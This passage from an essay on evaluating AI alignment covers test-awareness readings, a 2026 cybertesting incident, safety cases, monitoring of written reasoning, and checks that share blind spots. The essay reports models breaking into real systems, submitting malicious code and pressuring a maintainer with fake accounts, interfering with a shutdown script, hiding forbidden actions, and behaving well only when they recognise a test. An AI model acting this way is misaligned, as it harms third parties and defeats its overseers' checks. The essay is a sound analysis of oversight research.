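Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so the team checked whether the readings changed in the expected direction. They ran the autoencoder on 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. This method flagged two real coding sessions, 4% of the sample, and both were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives a figure of 26% for one well-known coding benchmark. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the readings.

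These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly or how often a model suspects it is being tested. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the autoencoder flagged fewer responses than openly mentioned a test, because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the mention.

The autoencoder did better on Anthropic's 2025 auditing game. Agents that used it could find the hidden objective without the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not help them do this. This is the clearest case so far of white-box evidence replacing information that an outside assessor might lack. But the method worked only with activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had already located a relevant feature. When the activations came from two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned particular biases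 but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. An auditor looking for an unknown fault would not know which layer to use.

*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the concern that the method would also lose value if developers trained models to produce innocent-looking translations. The models might learn to produce them without changing their behavior.

### Inquiries after an incident

A cybersecurity test in July 2026 exposed a real fault that no one was looking for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.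 In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

What can be concluded about the model from the incident depends heavily on whether it knew that its targets were real. In August, the institute's researchers were not sure whether it did, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the test as a simulation and ran it again for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.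 Other companies' models behaved similarly.

These findings are all behavioural evidence, drawn from what the model did, wrote and answered. They show that its stated reason was a bad one, but not whether that reason caused the attack or merely accompanied it. Finding "these people are simulated" in the activations would not settle this either, since it would only repeat what the model had written. A better test would use the method applied to Sonnet 4.5, suppressing the representation of a simulation to see whether the attacks stop. If they continued, the belief was probably an excuse, and if they stopped, it probably played a part, though the same doubts would remain about what else the steering had changed.

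The inquiries also did not establish why newer models behaved better in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

Searches can miss faults, as one did in an earlier set of incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems after a misconfiguration connected it to the internet. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts, and a fourth case turned up among them in August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million in which a first pass had found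 signs of internet access. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

Finding all four is encouraging, but a search that misses half of such cases would still find all four one time in 16. The first pass also looked only for signs of internet access, so it had little chance of finding other kinds of misconduct. The reviewer was a model from the same family as the models under review, and a commenter on Anthropic's auditing agents had asked whether a misaligned model would report its own faults.

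Auditors could try to estimate how many faults they missed, much as ecologists estimate how many animals they failed to catch. Suppose one auditor finds 20 faults and a second, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are on the first auditor's list. The second auditor has found half of the first one's faults, so 15 is probably about half of the total. That suggests 30 faults, of which the two have found 25. The estimate assumes that the faults one auditor misses are no harder for the other to find. Both auditors would miss a fault that appears only when the model classifies its input as very unlikely to be a test, and the estimate would not include it.

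## What developers now rest safety claims on

An audit that finds nothing is not enough by itself to decide whether to release a model. Someone has to weigh it with everything else known about the model and judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Engineers in older industries set out such decisions in safety cases, and AI developers have begun to write similar documents.

### How a safety case is built

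A safety case begins with a claim, for example that a coding agent will not deliberately sabotage its developer's safety research over the next six months. The writers break this claim into smaller ones that together imply it, and support each with evidence. They also state their assumptions, which the argument depends on but the evidence doesn't establish.

If the developer gives the agent 5,000 simulated projects and finds no sabotage, the transcripts are the evidence. To infer the main claim from them, the developer must assume that the simulated projects resemble real ones and that the agent didn't behave well merely because it recognised a simulation. A critic could attack the evidence by finding a transcript that reviewers had misread, or the assumptions by showing that the agent can tell simulations from real work. Either way, readers could see which part of the argument had failed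 and how much else depended on it, which they couldn't do with a list of test scores.

A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Only the last is a claim about the model's trustworthiness, and knowledge of the network's internals should help most in supporting it. In 2024 Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, sketched three arguments that might one day rule out sabotage by a more capable model, one of which relied mainly on mechanistic interpretability. The cases Anthropic has since published for real models rely much less on evidence from the models' internals.

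### Anthropic's argument in 2026

The first of these cases, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), came out in October 2025. It assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Reviewers inside Anthropic and at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, agreed with the rating but questioned some of the arguments and evidence for it.

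In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that past experience gave little reason to expect Claude Opus 4.6 to have dangerous goals, that an assessment of the model had found none, and that the model was not capable of undermining that assessment. Under the last claim, Anthropic listed "exploratory" interpretability work alongside tests of the model's ability to commit sabotage, checks on whether its written reasoning was honest, and exercises with deliberately flawed models.

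Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more elaborate argument, covering Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that the company uses only internally. The report calls a computation misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. The definition, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that full understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". The report's safety claim is therefore about what happens inside the network, but much of the evidence for it comes from the models' behaviour and written reasoning.

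One of the main claims is that the models have no unknown, severe misalignment that would show up across a broad range of inputs. Anthropic gives four grounds for this claim.

| Ground | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments that deliberately train models to misbehave | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way these particular models were trained | Somewhat unlikely |
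| The assessment of the models' alignment | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four grounds for it. This would be reasonable if the grounds were independent, but they share an assumption. Experience with earlier models and the assessment are reassuring only if the models weren't hiding anything. Both therefore depend on a separate claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the abilities needed to evade oversight without leaving signs. As thezvi points out, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

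Anthropic supports the claim about covert capabilities with tests in which its models did badly at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at chosen moments. This is real evidence, since a model that can't plan an attack silently will probably reveal one. But a model with strong covert capabilities might also be able to hide them when tested, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations.

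The company is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in circumstances narrow enough for training and testing to miss. thezvi doubts that this is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment, because the model might misbehave whenever it assigns a very low probability to being tested, or when it has a great deal to gain. Such a model could pass every test and still misbehave throughout deployment.

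Taken at face value, the claims imply that the risk is very low. Anthropic rated it as low to allow for uncertainty, and kept that rating in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change from "very low" to the company's discovery that its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The incidents weren't catastrophic, but they showed that the company could miss serious misconduct for months, and several of its arguments depend on it noticing such misconduct.

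### What internal evidence can support

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in *Whatever the Odds*, Henry, 2026). Anthropic's practice is consistent with this. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), tools that translate activations into words now underlie monitors that the company runs on its models in everyday use, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

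Developers rely more on reading what a model writes while it works through a problem. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend using this alongside other safety methods. They warn that it misses some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, and that changes in how developers train models could destroy its value. For example, a developer who penalises a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to leave them out. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that training had put a good deal of grading pressure on the models' written reasoning.

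More capable models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Silent reasoning is one of the covert capabilities that Anthropic said its models lacked in August, so that part of the argument is weaker for the newer model. Silent reasoning also makes internal evidence more valuable, because a monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on written reasoning. However, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

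### Two checks with the same blind spot

Since no single method is reliable enough, developers combine several. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda defended this "Swiss cheese" approach, in which each layer of protection has holes but a fault causes harm only if it gets through every layer. How well this works depends on whether the layers miss the same faults.

Suppose a developer has two checks that each miss 10% of faulty models. If their failures are independent, the second check catches 90% of the faulty models the first one misses, so together they miss 1%. If both checks miss the same models, together they still miss 10%.

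A partial overlap is more realistic. Suppose 5% of faulty models recognise tests and always get past both checks. If each check misses 10% of faulty models overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the rest, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. If the checks fail independently on the rest, both miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3% of all faulty models.

| Number of checks | Missed if failures are independent | Missed if 5% of faulty models evade every check | Missed if failures coincide |
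|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% | 10% |

After the second check, more checks of the same kind add almost nothing. A developer who assumed that the checks failed independently would estimate that four of them miss one faulty model in 10,000, when they actually miss one in 20. Testing the checks on models with planted faults wouldn't reveal this error unless some of those models could recognise tests.

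Test recognition is a particularly troublesome common cause of failure because it can defeat checks that seem unrelated. If a model behaves well because it realises that a scenario is artificial, a reviewer who watches its actions sees nothing wrong, and a second reviewer who reads its written reasoning may see nothing wrong either. Even a tool that reads its activations may find no plan to do harm, because the model never formed one during the test.

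Such a tool might still detect that the model recognised the test, so the developer would know to give the result less weight. Anthropic now checks for this in its automated audits. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge model scores how strongly the activations connect the idea of a test to something the model chose to do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 passed the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't report how this changed the model's behaviour. Without the direction and size of the effect, readers know that the audit is less reliable than it looks but can't correct for it.

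Reviewers can also share blind spots. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which gives METR's comments on the August case, was based only on Anthropic's report. A careful outsider with only that report can find gaps in the reasoning, but any mistakes in the evidence will carry over into the review. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. Claude raised a useful concern that developers who know what their tests measure may end up training models to do well on those tests, but a model from the family being assessed is a poor independent check.

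Another check adds the most when it would fail for a different reason than the existing ones. Tests that run the model share a weakness, because the model may recognize a test and behave differently. Analyzing the weights without running the model would be ideal because it would avoid this problem, but nobody can yet do this for a commercial model. A cruder approach, which Anthropic used with Sonnet 4.5, is to steer the model away from the idea of a test.

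### Why the laboratories changed direction

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the more ambitious hope in an essay called *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The company aimed to have tools by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in a model. Amodei compared these tools to a brain scan and warned that very powerful models might arrive before anyone could examine them properly. A commenter on *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability* recalls a more cautious forecast from Amodei, that interpretability would take five to ten years to become as good as an MRI scan.

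By July 2025, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. According to Wiblin, Nanda saw no way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy systems as capable as people. Nanda had once thought interpretability had a low chance of enormous success, but now thought moderate success was likely. Tools that recognised 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be very useful if other methods covered the rest.

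*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned from full reverse engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that two experiences shaped the decision. One was the steering of Sonnet 4.5, to which Nanda believes years of attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing. The other was the team's work on sparse autoencoders. The researchers spent months improving the reconstructions without learning whether the method was useful, and found out only when they compared it with simple probes on practical tasks.

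The team now prefers questions about single actions. If a model puts a security hole into monitoring software, its developers need to know whether it was malicious or confused, because the two call for different responses. Investigators can collect evidence about that one act. To clear the whole model, they would have to show that it would not act maliciously on any input, and the team considers interpretability too incomplete and imprecise for that.

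An investigation that Nanda described to Wiblin shows how narrow such a question can be. A model working on maths problems had interfered with a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. In the model's reasoning, the researchers found concern about not finishing the problems, or suspicion that the script was the real puzzle. When they added a line saying that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance stopped completely. They didn't need to examine the model's activations. The result is strong evidence that the model had misunderstood what its users wanted, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat a shutdown in a different setting.

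Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly pursued a complete account of how networks work, and now concentrates on research likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed partly because the complete account has proved difficult, and partly because investigators and developers need help with practical problems. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Developers also need monitors that don't rely on written reasoning, and ways to predict how training will change a model.

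These decisions are stronger evidence about what researchers can achieve in the next few years than about what is possible, since both teams were choosing under time pressure and had other useful work to do. They also leave part of Amodei's goal intact, because a tool could detect most problems without explaining the whole network, though that would fall far short of certifying that a model has none.

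### Whether complete understanding is still worth pursuing

More time might resolve Nanda's objection, but not that of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In a 2025 article, Hendrycks called the quest for mechanistic explanations misguided, arguing that large networks resemble weather systems and brains, which scientists can't usefully explain by listing what each small part does. Hendrycks would instead study networks from the top down, through patterns of activity spread across many neurons, and use those patterns to monitor and control a model.

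*Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability* argues that researchers can show that a "horse" feature is active on a particular sentence about horses, but safety requires a way to tell, for any sentence, whether the model takes it to be about horses. The post compares this with the gap between knowing that one substance causes cancer and being able to tell whether any given substance does. Nanda largely agrees but thinks that guarantees are "obviously doomed by all methods", because networks are far too complex. If so, the lack of guarantees is no reason to prefer another kind of safety research. Researchers have proved useful bounds for small networks, so Nanda's claim is too strong there, but nothing comparable exists for a commercial model.

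Leo Gao argues that people who know why a method works can better foresee its failure, an objection to the pragmatic approach that is hard to answer. Google DeepMind's team tests its methods on current models and hopes that the successful ones will also work on later models. Henry, who builds interpretability tools, acknowledges that these tools depend on a network representing concepts as directions in its activations, and that a much more capable model might not do so.

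The pragmatic approach still seems the better choice for anyone who has to oversee a model this year, since it has already exposed a misleading safety score. But it doesn't lead to a certificate, and the researchers who adopted it don't claim it does. A certificate would depend on Gao's or ARC's approach succeeding, or on developers switching to networks built for analysis, such as the weight-sparse models.

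### How drugs and aircraft differ

Regulators approve many products that nobody fully understands. A commenter on *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability* points out that doctors don't know how most drugs work, and that only a 20-year study could firmly rule out that a drug kills people after 20 years. Regulators approve drugs sooner than that, and the results have mostly been good. The commenter suggests building confidence in interpretability tools the same way, by training models to misbehave and checking whether the tools find the fault.

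Drug trials deserve this confidence because a drug has the same chemistry inside and outside the trial. Trial patients may be healthier or younger than later patients, but researchers can measure these differences and recruit different patients. A drug can't recognise a clinical trial and suppress its side effects until the trial ends. If it could, a larger trial would only make doctors more confident in a misleading result.

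Aircraft manufacturers rely more on analysis than developers of large language models do. Manufacturers choose designs whose behaviour engineers can calculate, and then test the calculations. For example, engineers calculate how a wing will bend from its shape and materials, and manufacturers load a real wing to one and a half times the greatest force they expect it to meet in service. The test is convincing partly because it checks a prediction and partly because the wing would bend the same way if nobody were measuring it. Developers of large language models can measure how their models behave but cannot calculate it in advance. They could narrow this gap by training networks that are easier to analyse, but with present methods this would make the models far more expensive or less capable.

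Both comparisons can fail even if the AI model isn't hostile. A model that behaves better only because a test reminds it of its principles would also give developers a misleading record. A model deliberately hiding something would be worse, because it might look for weaknesses in the checks, and its failures would then cluster where developers weren't checking.

Sports authorities have more experience with this problem, since athletes who take banned drugs try to pass the tests. The authorities test without notice and store samples for up to ten years so that laboratories can retest them with newer methods. Several Olympic medallists have lost their medals years after a clean result. AI developers could keep old weights and transcripts and re-examine them as their tools improve, although they would learn of any faults found this way only after people had relied on the model.
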